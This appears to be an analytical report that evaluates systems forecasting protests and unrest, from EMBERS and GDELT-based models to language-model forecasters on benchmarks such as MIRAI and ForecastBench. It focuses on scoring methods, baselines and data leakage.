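In their paper on the planned protest model, Muthiah and colleagues used a somewhat stricter test. They matched a forecast to a protest only if the two locations were within 300 km. This is still generous, because a circle of that radius is larger than Uruguay. In March 2014 the model had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.51.

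| Source of the announcement | Precision | Recall | Lead time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.57 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.82 |
| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.44 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.08 |

The three recall figures add up to 0.53, almost the same as the combined figure, so the sources rarely announced the same protest. The model's matched warnings were also fairly accurate in date and location. For news and blogs, the average date score was 0.86 and the average location score was 0.81, or errors of about one day and 57 km. For Twitter, the errors were about half a day and 33 km.

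This is better evidence of skill than the overall precision, because one model, with a known method, had to get both the date and the approximate place right. But recall varied widely by country. It was 0.69 in Venezuela, which was in the middle of mass protests, but 0.27 in Mexico, 0.06 in Ecuador and 0.03 in El Salvador.

Muthiah and colleagues also narrowed the permitted date gap from seven days to one and found that quality fell only slightly. They don't report how this affected precision and recall, which would show how many matches are lost under the stricter rule.

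### Compared with forecasts from recent history

The developers, not MITRE, compared EMBERS with the base-rate model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report average quality for the last four months of 2013, using both versions of the location score.

| | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBERS, by country, state and city | 3.16 | 3.12 | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Base-rate model, by country, state and city | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.44 |
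| EMBERS, by distance | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Base-rate model, by distance | 2.90 | 2.84 | 3.00 | 2.92 |

In September, EMBERS scored about 44% of the way from the base-rate model's 2.5 to a perfect 4. With the distance-based score, its lead was smaller, at around half a point, because the base-rate model gained more from the partial credit given for a nearby city.

A March 2014 preprint by Ramakrishnan and colleagues put EMBERS's lead at 0.4 points under the lenient rules and 1.0 under the strict ones. The published version put it at 0.7 and 0.5, so the lead went from being larger under the strict rules to being smaller under them. Neither version explains the change. EMBERS was ahead in all of these comparisons, but reporting scores to two decimal places overstates how certain the size of its lead is.

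Selection may account for part of it. Tuning EMBERS's filter to withhold more doubtful warnings raised the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2 but lowered recall. Quality is scored only on matched warnings, so any system can raise its average by withholding the warnings it rates as doubtful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not describe a similar filter for the base-rate model.

The separate results for each of the five models point the same way:

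| Model | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Baseline (repeats recent protests) | 3.00 |
| Cascades (Argentina and Venezuela only) | 3.00 |
| Dynamic query expansion | 2.97 |
| Volume-based | 2.88 |
| Planned protest | 2.76 |
| All models combined | 3.11 |

The baseline model, which only repeated recent entries from MITRE's list, had the highest quality in five of the ten countries and came within 0.11 points of the full system's score. The base-rate model, which also used only MITRE's list, scored about 2.5 in the preceding months. Restricting forecasts to protests that recur apparently added about half a point, which is most of EMBERS's advantage over the base-rate model.

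The other models could still be useful, because the baseline could forecast only the kinds of protest that had recently repeated. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reasonably argue that EMBERS needed several models to cover enough protests. But the fairest test of the news and social media data would have been how much they improved on the baseline at the same recall, and the team did not publish that comparison.

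EMBERS beat the base-rate model more clearly on perfect scores. From April to November 2013, it produced almost twice as many warnings with the full 4 points, according to Muthiah and colleagues. These warnings had the right day, city, reason and group, and were right about violence, which is hard to do by luck. Probably fewer than one in ten EMBERS warnings was right in every detail. The chart of monthly perfect scores goes no higher than 70, while EMBERS sent an average of about 800 warnings a month in its first 15 months, though that figure may include some disease and election forecasts.

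### Unusual protests and sudden surges

A forecast based on recent history does well when the next month resembles the last three. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on protests that were far more numerous than in the previous three months. In months of major uprisings, such as June 2013, EMBERS beat the base-rate model by nearly 0.5, apparently in quality points. In more normal months, such as November 2013, the two performed about equally. This seems inconsistent with the earlier table, where EMBERS led by 0.74 in November, but that table covers all protests and this comparison covers only the unusual ones.

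Muthiah and colleagues later took a similar approach with recall. They sorted protests by country, group and reason, and used the previous three months to estimate how many of each kind to expect. They scaled these estimates to the current month's total and labelled a kind of protest surprising if its count was more than five standard deviations from the estimate. They found 13 such cases between May 2013 and October 2014, including Brazil's protests of June and July 2013, Uruguay's minimum-wage protests and Mexico's protests over 43 missing students. EMBERS had higher recall than the base-rate model in these cases, and Muthiah and colleagues conclude that it forecast such surges consistently while the base-rate model could not.

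The base-rate model was bound to fail this test because it sets its number of warnings from past protests. If a country had 60 protests in the last three months, the model issues about 20 warnings for the next month. If 200 protests then occur, its recall cannot exceed 10%, however good its warnings are. EMBERS could send more warnings as soon as calls to protest increased in the news and on social media. That is an advantage, but it lets a system score well by reacting quickly to a surge that has already begun. In Brazil in June 2013, EMBERS missed the first rise in protests and then tracked their growth.

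The individual cases give a better sense of what this reaction was worth:

- On June 27, 2013, about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near the stadium in Fortaleza, Brazil, during a Confederations Cup semi-final. EMBERS had issued a warning the day before.
- For the protests at the last matches in Rio de Janeiro and Salvador on June 30, it had issued warnings dated June 28 and 29, which the team counts as successes.
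- In Venezuela in early 2014, EMBERS picked up some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal, and correctly forecast that students would lead the protests and that they would turn violent.
- In Mexico in October 2014, its warnings rose about three days ahead of the protests over the missing students.
- In Colombia it forecast the truckers' strike of February 2015 from the start but predicted too many protests for February 11 and 12.

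Muthiah and colleagues chose these cases themselves and present them alongside several misses. Most of the evidence is charts in which the number of warnings rises and falls with the number of protests. A good fit shows that EMBERS forecast the right level of unrest in a country, but not that its warnings named the right cities.

### Removing news or social media

Muthiah and colleagues also tested what each kind of source contributed by running EMBERS without it. The percentages are changes from the full system.

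| | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without news and blogs | −16.48% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Without social media | +8.42% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Removing news and blogs cut lead time by more than half, probably because organisers' plans tend to reach the press well before a protest, while much social media discussion is about the present. Social media added a third of the recall, but it made warnings later and less accurate on average, and much more likely to match no actual event.

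The changes in precision and recall also show how many warnings depended on each source. When social media was removed, EMBERS matched 67% as many protests as before and its precision was 1.79 times as high, so it must have sent only about 37% as many warnings. Social media was therefore behind nearly two-thirds of the warnings but only a third of the matched protests. By the same calculation, removing news and blogs eliminated about 36% of the warnings and 14% of the matches.

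These results probably come from a different version of EMBERS than the one that achieved the final scores. Precision cannot exceed 1, so a system whose precision can rise by 79% must have started at 0.56 or below. EMBERS's official precision was 0.94 at month 24 and 0.87 at month 36. The tested version presumably let more doubtful warnings through, and a well-tuned filter would have caught some of the noise from social media.

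The extra false alarms probably came from the models that inferred unrest from the volume, vocabulary or spread of ordinary tweets, not from the use of tweets as such. In March 2014, when the planned protest model found an explicit call to protest in a tweet with at least 20 retweets, 97% of its warnings matched a protest, even with the 300 km limit.

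## Academic models tested on past news and social media data

EMBERS sent its warnings before the events happened, but researchers have tested most academic models of unrest only on past news and tweets. These tests can cover countries where nobody compiles a list like MITRE's. They also tend to produce higher scores than live forecasting would, and the papers usually include enough detail to show why.

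### News tone before the Arab Spring

In September 2011, seven months after Hosni Mubarak resigned, the computer scientist Kalev Leetaru published "Culturomics 2.0". According to its abstract, reprinted on the research blog beSpacific, the tone of world news had forecast the revolutions in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Leetaru later helped create GDELT.

*News Mining Might Have Predicted Arab Spring* (Ball, 2011) describes how Leetaru measured the tone of news in the Summary of World Broadcasts, a collection that British intelligence began just before the Second World War and that now covers more than 130 countries. Software scored tone as a single number based on words such as "terrible", "awful" and "good", with the long-term average set at zero. In early 2011, Egypt's tone fell to a level it had reached only once before in three decades, and the tone of articles that named Mubarak was the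 lowest ever. Tunisia and Libya showed similar drops, after about ten years of gradual decline. In Saudi Arabia, where people also talked of an uprising, the tone was negative in March 2011 but showed no worsening trend, and the rulers stayed in power.

The trend gave no date, so nobody could score it as a forecast. Leetaru argued only that it showed a country's growing vulnerability to a sudden shock. He also chose the countries after their revolts. According to the captions in GDELT Project's *Culturomics 2.0*, each country's chart stops on the eve of its uprising. This keeps reports of the protests out of the data, but choosing that cutoff requires already knowing the date of the uprising. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux told Ball that early signs are much easier to find when you know where to look.

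A fairer test would apply one rule to every country, such as raising an alarm whenever a country's tone falls to a level it has reached in only two months in 30 years, as Egypt's did. If each of 130 countries had two such months, the rule would raise 260 alarms, or almost nine a year, and very few of them could have come before a revolution.

*Can We Forecast Conflict?* (Leetaru, 2013) was a more systematic test. Leetaru used software to extract 29 million events from 4.7 million articles by Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and China's Xinhua. He then used a simple classifier to look for wording that tended to come before certain kinds of events, starting with Xinhua's articles and Egypt. He concluded, more modestly than in 2011, that even rudimentary models "may have significant forecasting potential". But the events came from the same news agencies as the wording, so the classifier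 could also succeed by learning what an agency tends to write next.

### Protests that people announce

In *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, Kallus (2014) used a more direct signal, statements about future protests. The data came from Recorded Future, a company whose software scanned over 300,000 websites in seven languages and tagged each mention of an event with the event's date. On June 5, 2013, for example, people on Twitter were calling for a demonstration in Beirut on June 9 against Hezbollah's role in the Syrian war. Western media did not cover the demonstration until the day it happened, when clashes left one protester dead.

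Kallus wanted to forecast protests that drew unusual attention. A three-day stretch counted if same-day mainstream reports of protest averaged at least 2.875 times the country's normal level. About 6% of stretches met this test in the 18 countries studied, which ranged from Italy to Indonesia. Each day, a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote) forecast whether such a stretch would follow over the next three days. Its inputs covered the previous ten days:

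- the number of protest reports
- how violent their wording was
- how many news reports and tweets mentioned a protest due in the next three days

Kallus trained the model on data from January 2011 to early March 2013 and tested it on the following four months. The comparison forecast was that the next three days would be like today. The main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of protests correctly predicted and the share of quiet periods correctly identified. A forecaster with no information scores 50%.

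| | Random forest | Same as today |
|---|---|---|
| Protest stretches caught | 75.5% | 27.0% |
| Quiet stretches identified | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Precision, if 6% of stretches have a protest | about 14% | about 22% |

The model caught nearly three times as many protests by raising an alarm about a third of the time, but only about one alarm in seven was right. Such a model could still be useful to a company deciding when to tell its staff to work from home.

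When Kallus forecast 37 cities and judged press attention by one standard for all of them, balanced accuracy rose to 85.2% and AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Much of the increase probably reflects Cairo, which had 40% of the protest stretches in the test period. Warning of protests in Cairo every day, and nowhere else, would have caught those 40% with very few false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of nearly 70%.

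The paper's main case is Egypt in 2013. From June 6, the model consistently forecast significant protests around June 30, the anniversary of Mohamed Morsi becoming president. Huge protests followed, and the army removed Morsi on July 3 in a coup the model did not forecast. The protest date was already widely known, and US Secretary of State John Kerry had publicly asked people to demonstrate peacefully that weekend. Spontaneous protests broke out early, on June 28. The model had forecast protests for that day on almost every day from June 10, though with less certainty. On June 28, before the army issued its ultimatum, the model also forecast that significant protests would continue for weeks.

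Kallus concludes that social media data can predict major events in a way that goes beyond mainstream news. Kallus does not report how the model performed without Twitter data, so it is unclear how much the tweets added.

The HRL team, Compton and colleagues, also looked for announcements, but in individual posts instead of counts. Their system had been producing forecasts since December 2012, so it is a useful check on the purely retrospective studies. On March 1, 2013, it found 144,167 tweets with a protest word such as "huelga" (strike). Only 1,512 of these mentioned a future date, and the system could place only 36 on a map. Only about 20% of posts with a protest word were about unrest, but of the 2,859 posts the team read that had passed the filters, all but 108 were relevant.

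From July to November 2013, the system made 2,596 forecasts, and the team found news articles about 4,825 separate events. A forecast matched an event only if the date was exactly right and the location was within 100 km, which is much stricter than IARPA's seven-day rule. Of the forecasts, 1,192 matched, for a precision of 46% and a recall of at most 25%. Over the system's first 15 months, the average forecast came 3.8 days before the date it named.

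Irrelevant posts can explain only a few of the failures. Some predicted protests may never have taken place, and newspapers may have ignored others. Some forecasts probably had the wrong city, because the system often estimated the location from where the post's retweeters lived. The system also had trouble with sudden growth. A chart by Compton and colleagues shows that it underestimated the first wave of Brazil's protests in June 2013, though it caught the sharp rise late in the month.

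Cadena and colleagues report an accuracy above 0.75 for their model of protest cascades on Twitter. For Brazil's June 2013 protests, which they call a "black swan", accuracy was 0.83. But in a month when protests happen on most days, a forecaster can be right most of the time by predicting one every day.

Similar signals exist in China despite censorship. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, the country's main microblogging site. Millions of the posts discussed protests and helped to predict specific events.

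### GDELT as both input and outcome

The HRL and Virginia Tech teams scored their forecasts against lists that people had compiled from newspapers, but many researchers have no such list. In *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Deng and Ning (2021) note that event data typically serve as both the model's input and the record of what happened. Access is probably a big reason, since their survey lists GDELT and ICEWS as open to everyone and the Gold Standard Report as closed.

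In *Predicting Social Unrest Events with Hidden Markov Models Using GDELT* (2017), Qiao, Li and colleagues found no public ground truth for unrest in Southeast Asia, so they used GDELT's own protest records instead.

A hidden Markov model assumes that a situation moves through stages that nobody can observe directly, and that each stage makes some observations more likely than others. Qiao and colleagues proposed five stages: appeal, accusation, refusal, escalation and eruption. For each day, the model received seven numbers from GDELT, which were the shares of news mentions about demands, disapproval, rejections, threats and protests, plus the average tone and the average Goldstein score.

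They trained one model on the ten-day periods that came before weeks of unrest and another on the periods before quiet weeks. To make a forecast, they calculated how probable the latest ten days were under each model, and predicted unrest if

$$\log P(O \mid \lambda_U) - \log P(O \mid \lambda_Q) > \varepsilon$$

Here *O* is the latest ten days of data, *λ_U* is the unrest model, *λ_Q* is the quiet model and *ε* is a cut-off, set at 6. With natural logarithms, this means the data had to be about 400 times as probable under the unrest model as under the quiet model.

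Qiao and colleagues trained the models on data from 2001 to 2013 and tested them on the 112 weeks starting in January 2014. The scores are balanced accuracy.

| Country | Unrest weeks in the test | Hidden Markov model | Logistic regression | Historical frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 12 | 0.861 | 0.678 | 0.531 |
| Indonesia | 7 | 0.705 | 0.600 | 0.508 |
| Philippines | 9 | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.481 |
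| Cambodia | 7 | 0.694 | 0.649 | 0.516 |
| Malaysia | 8 | 0.683 | 0.591 | 0.476 |

The paper reports that its hidden Markov model beat the baseline by 34 to 62%. That baseline predicted unrest at its historical rate, so it was bound to score about 0.5. The paper did not compare the model with a forecast that next week will be like this week, which would have been a much better test. The comparison with logistic regression is fairer but rests on very few events. In Cambodia, correctly predicting one more of the seven unrest weeks would raise the score by about 0.07, which is more than the hidden Markov model's entire lead over logistic regression.

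The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. A week counted as unrest if GDELT recorded far more mentions of protest than was normal for the country. Suppose GDELT usually records 20 mentions a day in a country. A march on Sunday brings 600, and for the next week, articles about the arrests and damage bring 100 a day, which the software records as new protests. A model that has learned how long stories stay in the news can forecast unrest for the following week from Sunday's burst, and it will be counted as correct even if nobody marches again.

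Qiao and colleagues inspected their list of unrest weeks and judged that it reflected real events well. But their ten biggest Thai episodes include a January 2003 campaign by supporters of Connacht, an Irish rugby team, and a December 2015 protest outside the Thai embassy in Myanmar. The embassy protest fell in the test period, so one of Thailand's twelve unrest weeks was probably about a protest in another country. Such errors are not surprising, since only about one in five GDELT protest links in the 2016 audit led to a real protest.

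Forecasters often predict a series from its own past. HydraNet, a 2025 neural network that forecasts conflict deaths, does this. Using the same record to make and test forecasts becomes a problem when the record's errors are predictable, because predicting those errors raises the model's measured accuracy.

Korkmaz and colleagues gave their model 100 daily variables from GDELT and ICEWS but scored it against MITRE's independent list, so it got no credit for predicting its own sources' records. Only one of the 100, GDELT's count of fighting in Argentina, was among the strongest predictors in any of the six countries. Their model and region differ from those of Qiao and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that GDELT data predict GDELT's own records much better than they predict protests.

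Later researchers have mostly tried more powerful models. Qiao, Zhang and Deng (2020), in *Learning Evolutionary Stages with Hidden Semi-Markov Model for Predicting Social Unrest Events*, used a model that also accounts for how long each stage of unrest lasts. On GDELT data from the same five countries, it beat the older kind of model by 5.3 to 16.8%. The GDELT Project's *Civil Unrest Event Forecasting Using Graphical And Sequential Neural Networks* describes how a Chinese team feeds sequences of past events to a neural network. Such models can find subtler patterns in event data, but some of those patterns will come from how reporters cover events and how software codes them.

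Recent models have scored lower when predicting concrete events such as blocked highways. For example, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti reported an AUC of 0.677 for Bolivia.

### Predicting tomorrow's protest from today's

Frequent protests make a simple forecast look skilful. Suppose a country has protests on 24 of 30 days, with the six quiet days in a row mid-month. A forecaster who always predicts that tomorrow will be like today makes only two mistakes, a false alarm on the first quiet day and a miss on the day protests resume. With 23 hits, precision and recall are both 96%, even though the forecaster failed to predict the only time that protests started.

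The same rule does much worse if the six quiet days are scattered, because it raises a false alarm on each quiet day and misses the protest on the day after. With 18 hits, six false alarms and six misses, precision and recall fall to 75%. Forecasting a protest every day would give a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. Which simple forecast is better therefore depends on how the quiet days are spread, and a careful study needs to report results for both.

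Korkmaz and colleagues compared their next-day model only with the rule that tomorrow will be like today. They acknowledge that this rule does well in countries with frequent protests. Their model scored better on average, or varied less, in five of the six countries. Their measure was F1, calculated from precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Their results can also be used to calculate the score for forecasting a protest every day. The figures below are averages over 30-day test periods, after 300 days of training.

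| Country | Days with a protest | Days the model forecast one | Model's F1 | F1 for "yes" every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 13 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 24 | 26 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Colombia | 14 | 26 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Mexico | 22 | 28 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Paraguay | 17 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Venezuela | 21 | 29 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In Paraguay and Venezuela, the model predicted a protest on about 29 days out of 30. Its almost 3,000 inputs added practically nothing beyond knowing that protests are common there. The gains in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia are larger, but data leakage probably inflates them.

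Information about the test period leaked into the forecasts through the cut-off that turned the model's probabilities into yes or no. Korkmaz and colleagues chose the cut-off separately for each test period, as the value that gave the highest F1 against the protests that occurred in that period. A live forecaster has to choose it in advance. A very low cut-off makes any model forecast a protest every day, so the model could not score below that simple forecast in any test period, even if its inputs were useless. (Paraguay appears to be an exception only because the last column comes from average counts.) Even a model that ranked the days at random would sometimes put a few quiet days at the bottom by luck, and choosing the cut-off afterwards would then raise its score above that of the simple forecast.

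The tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because Korkmaz and colleagues moved the 30-day test period forward by five days at a time. Each period shared 25 days with the one before, so one unusual month could affect many of the results.

They did at least train the model on earlier days than those they tested it on, as both Kallus and Qiao's team did. Splitting the days at random would be much worse, because the days of a ten-day strike would probably be divided between the training and test data. The model could then identify a day in the middle of the strike from the days on either side, including later ones that no forecaster could have seen.

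### Signals already in public view

Even with these objections, one finding holds up, which is that people often announce protests in public and software can find the announcements a few days ahead. The HRL forecasts are good evidence for this because the system made them before the events and they had to match the exact date. EMBERS's planned protest model also ran live and supports this finding.

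Accuracy dropped quickly the further ahead the forecast. Kallus's accuracy fell with lead time, and Qiao and colleagues usually got their best results one day ahead. The three-week warning in Egypt was possible because the protest date was public. None of these studies gives good evidence that a model can predict an unannounced protest weeks ahead.

Predicting which announced protests will become important is also harder than predicting that one will occur. The HRL team's test required only that a protest occur, and 46% of its forecasts matched one. Kallus's test required a protest to draw far more attention than usual, and only about 14% of the warnings were right. The two tests covered different countries and used different rules, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, a call to march gives the date and place but usually little information about how many people will come or how the police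 will react.

Even so, finding announcements can be useful. Anyone following Egypt in June 2013 knew that protests were planned for June 30. The Beirut protest was much easier to miss. The only advance press coverage Kallus found was in Arabic, and the many calls on Twitter were scattered among hundreds of millions of tweets a day. An Arabic-speaking analyst who followed Lebanon closely might have seen the announcements without help, but one responsible for 18 countries probably would not.

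## Language models as forecasters of unrest

Earlier systems could find a call to protest only if it used words their developers had anticipated. EMBERS's planned protest model, for example, relied on a fixed list of phrases. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can recognise an announcement however the organisers word it. Researchers now also use these models to make the forecasts themselves.

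### From a question to a probability

Forecasting with a language model starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as "Will truck drivers block a main highway in Bolivia before June 20?" The model suggests search terms, and software collects articles published before the forecast date. The model discards the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. It then reasons about the question in writing and gives a probability.

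Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for forecasting bots, has published the instructions its own bots use. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The model is also told that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions, but it will tend to lower the forecast for a first protest in a quiet place.

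The same model can give different answers to the same question, so developers usually run it several times. If five runs give 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.95, the median is 0.62, which the one extreme answer does not distort. Many developers also combine different models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that 86% of the winning bot makers in the fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts.

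Some systems then correct the probability, using the model's record on earlier questions:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the model's probability, *p′* is the corrected one, and *a* and *b* are fitted to past results. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.7, a forecast of 0.95 becomes 0.89. This method, called Platt scaling, improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Forecasts often need this correction because they are overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) summarises results from Nel (2025), who found that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and that most of them did worse than the base rate.

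This approach needs no keyword list, fixed set of protest groups or hand-made record of past protests in each country, and a user can ask about any grievance in ordinary language. But a language model usually forecasts only what it is asked about, whereas EMBERS scanned ten countries and issued warnings without being prompted. Covering 100 cities for each of the next seven days would take 700 questions a day. The 15 best bots in the fall 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question, so at that rate the total would be nearly $1,000 a day. A government could afford that, but it would still have no forecast for a town or type of event that nobody had thought to include.

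Language models can also do just one part of the forecasting. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti's study of Bolivian roadblocks used small models to turn headlines into numbers for a statistical forecast. One model, which needed no hand-labelled Bolivian examples, rated how closely each headline matched four descriptions: a confirmed roadblock, an announced march or roadblock, a strike or union demand, and something unrelated. However, the versions of the forecast that used only news did worse at nearly every horizon than those that included the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks. The headlines were therefore useful as an addition to the historical pattern but could not replace it.

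### Predicting what GDELT will record

*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as agents that could look things up and decide what to do next. Each question asked which types of event GDELT would record between two countries on a given date in November 2023. Before answering, the model could write short programs to search GDELT's earlier records and related news articles, read the results and search again.

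The main test gave 705 questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. The scores below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What GPT-3.5 could use | F1 for detailed event types |
|---|---|
| Nothing, immediate answer | 3.5 |
| Nothing, step-by-step reasoning | 10.5 |
| News articles only | 5.4 |
| Event records only | 26.9 |
| Event records and news articles | 29.6 |

Event records made by far the biggest difference. Adding news to them raised the score by 2.7 points, less than the typical variation between runs (3.7 points). The model did worse with news alone than when it reasoned step by step with no information. One example may show why. After reading that Australia's leader had visited China and agreed to ease tensions, the agent forecast cooperation between the two countries on November 18, but GDELT recorded more disapproval and accusations, as it had before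 the visit.

Stronger models did somewhat better. On a balanced subset of 100 questions, GPT-4o scored about 33, GPT-4 Turbo 30 and the small open model Mistral-7B under 7. Accuracy fell as the forecast horizon lengthened from one day to 90.

MIRAI is weak evidence about protest because it covers only events between countries, so it leaves out protests against a country's own government. It also uses GDELT for both inputs and outcomes, as Qiao and colleagues' study of Southeast Asia does, which can inflate the scores. Ye and colleagues' main results compare the agents only with one another. A rule that repeats the most common recent events for each pair of countries would have been a useful benchmark, and it might have done quite well, since most of the agents' accuracy came from event records.

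### Conflict forecasts with and without recent news

Two studies tested language models on armed conflict within countries, which is closer to unrest. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested monthly forecasts by GPT-4 and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, for Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. The models had to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and estimate the number of deaths. They did this first with only what they had learned in training, and then with a summary of three months of news, two GDELT averages and weekly death counts added.

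Without the extra information, GPT-4 was right about Sudan in 75% of months, but its precision and recall were exactly those of a model that gives the same answer every month. With the extra information, its accuracy fell to 73%, but its F1 score, averaged equally over the four outcomes, rose from 0.21 to 0.33, so it must have caught some of the changes. The extra information lowered both scores in Somalia, and it did not improve GPT-4's accuracy on the four outcomes in any of the five countries.

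Nemkova and colleagues conclude that retrieved information clearly helped GPT-4, but their tables have errors that weaken this claim. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without retrieval, to four decimal places. The largest apparent gains were for Israel, where the average error in predicted deaths fell from 218 to 94. But the tables list the same Israel scores for GPT-4 with news as for Llama-2 without it, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

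The second study, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), used a larger test and a better comparison. It asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B whether deaths in a country's armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries. The comparison was a logistic regression trained on earlier cases. Its inputs were 11 figures about recent violence and did not include the country.

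| Forecaster | F1, country and date only | F1, with recent ACLED event counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 | |
| Logistic regression (recent violence only) | | 0.402 |

GPT-4o did no better than always predicting escalation, and adding recent event counts made both GPT-4o and Llama worse overall. Their mistakes varied with the amount of press coverage. In the seven countries with the fewest English-language articles per violent event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four countries with the most, GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova argues that the models were classifying countries as dangerous or safe instead of forecasting change.

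The comparison is not quite fair to the language models. The regression had detailed figures on recent deaths and 968 past cases to learn from, while the models had only event counts and no examples. The regression caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, but it raised about 22 alarms to do so. It can't have foreseen Hamas's attack from the previous month's deaths, and may have flagged Israel only because a low death count is easy to exceed by 30%. Both studies also used models that are now old, without web search, so their results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. They do show that giving a model more data does not guarantee a better forecast.

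### When the model may already know the answer

Researchers can't delete later years from a commercial language model's training data the way developers of a statistical model can, because the company chooses the cut-off date. If the data runs to June and a test asks for a forecast of April, the model may recall April's protests instead of forecasting them. GPT-4 Turbo's data ran to December 2023, a month after the events in MIRAI. It scored no higher than GPT-4o, whose data ended in October, so recall probably made little difference there, but researchers often can't tell whether it has affected a score.

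*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to measure leakage. It sorts questions by how long before or after the model's cut-off they were settled and uses a separate measure, such as the human crowd's forecast, to account for difficulty. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.10 on questions settled just before the cut-off and 0.16 on those settled just after, while the crowd scores 0.14 on both. The two sets were about equally hard, so the gap of 0.06 probably comes mostly from leakage. Some of it could come from the model having fresher background knowledge for the earlier questions, and the method has to allow for this.

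Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after a given date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know the outcome.

Web searches can leak answers too, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found such leaks with both Google and DuckDuckGo. A newspaper may update an old article, the recorded date may be wrong, or a page may display current headlines beside an old story. For example, an article from May 2 about a planned march could now carry a link to "Three dead in Sunday's march". The order of the results can also leak information, because search engines rank old pages by what is relevant today.

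These problems have already led to doubtful claims. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Its search may also have returned articles published after the forecast date, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. Researchers can reduce such leakage by storing copies of web pages from that date, but the only sure way to avoid it is to ask about events that have not happened yet.

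### Live tests against human forecasters

The human standard in these tests comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, overlapping with its Open Source Indicators program. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of geopolitical events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It found that roughly the top 2% of volunteers stayed unusually accurate from year to year, and called them superforecasters.

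The volunteers' scores are not comparable with EMBERS's, because the volunteers answered questions that the tournament set, whereas EMBERS chose which events to warn about. Language models answer the same kind of question as the volunteers, so the two can be compared directly.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a live test that gives models 1,000 questions about the future every two weeks. The questions come from forecasting platforms, regularly updated datasets, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. In the first round, in July 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

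By October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, GPT-4.5 was ahead of the public but still behind the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which led, splits each question into smaller ones and searches for current information on them. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning before giving the final probability.

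In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which grew out of the IARPA tournament and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

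Another problem with the questions taken from markets, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that a system can score well by staying near the current market price, which ForecastBench gives to forecasters. That price is already a good forecast. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An analyst asking about a strike in a provincial town will rarely have a market price to start from.

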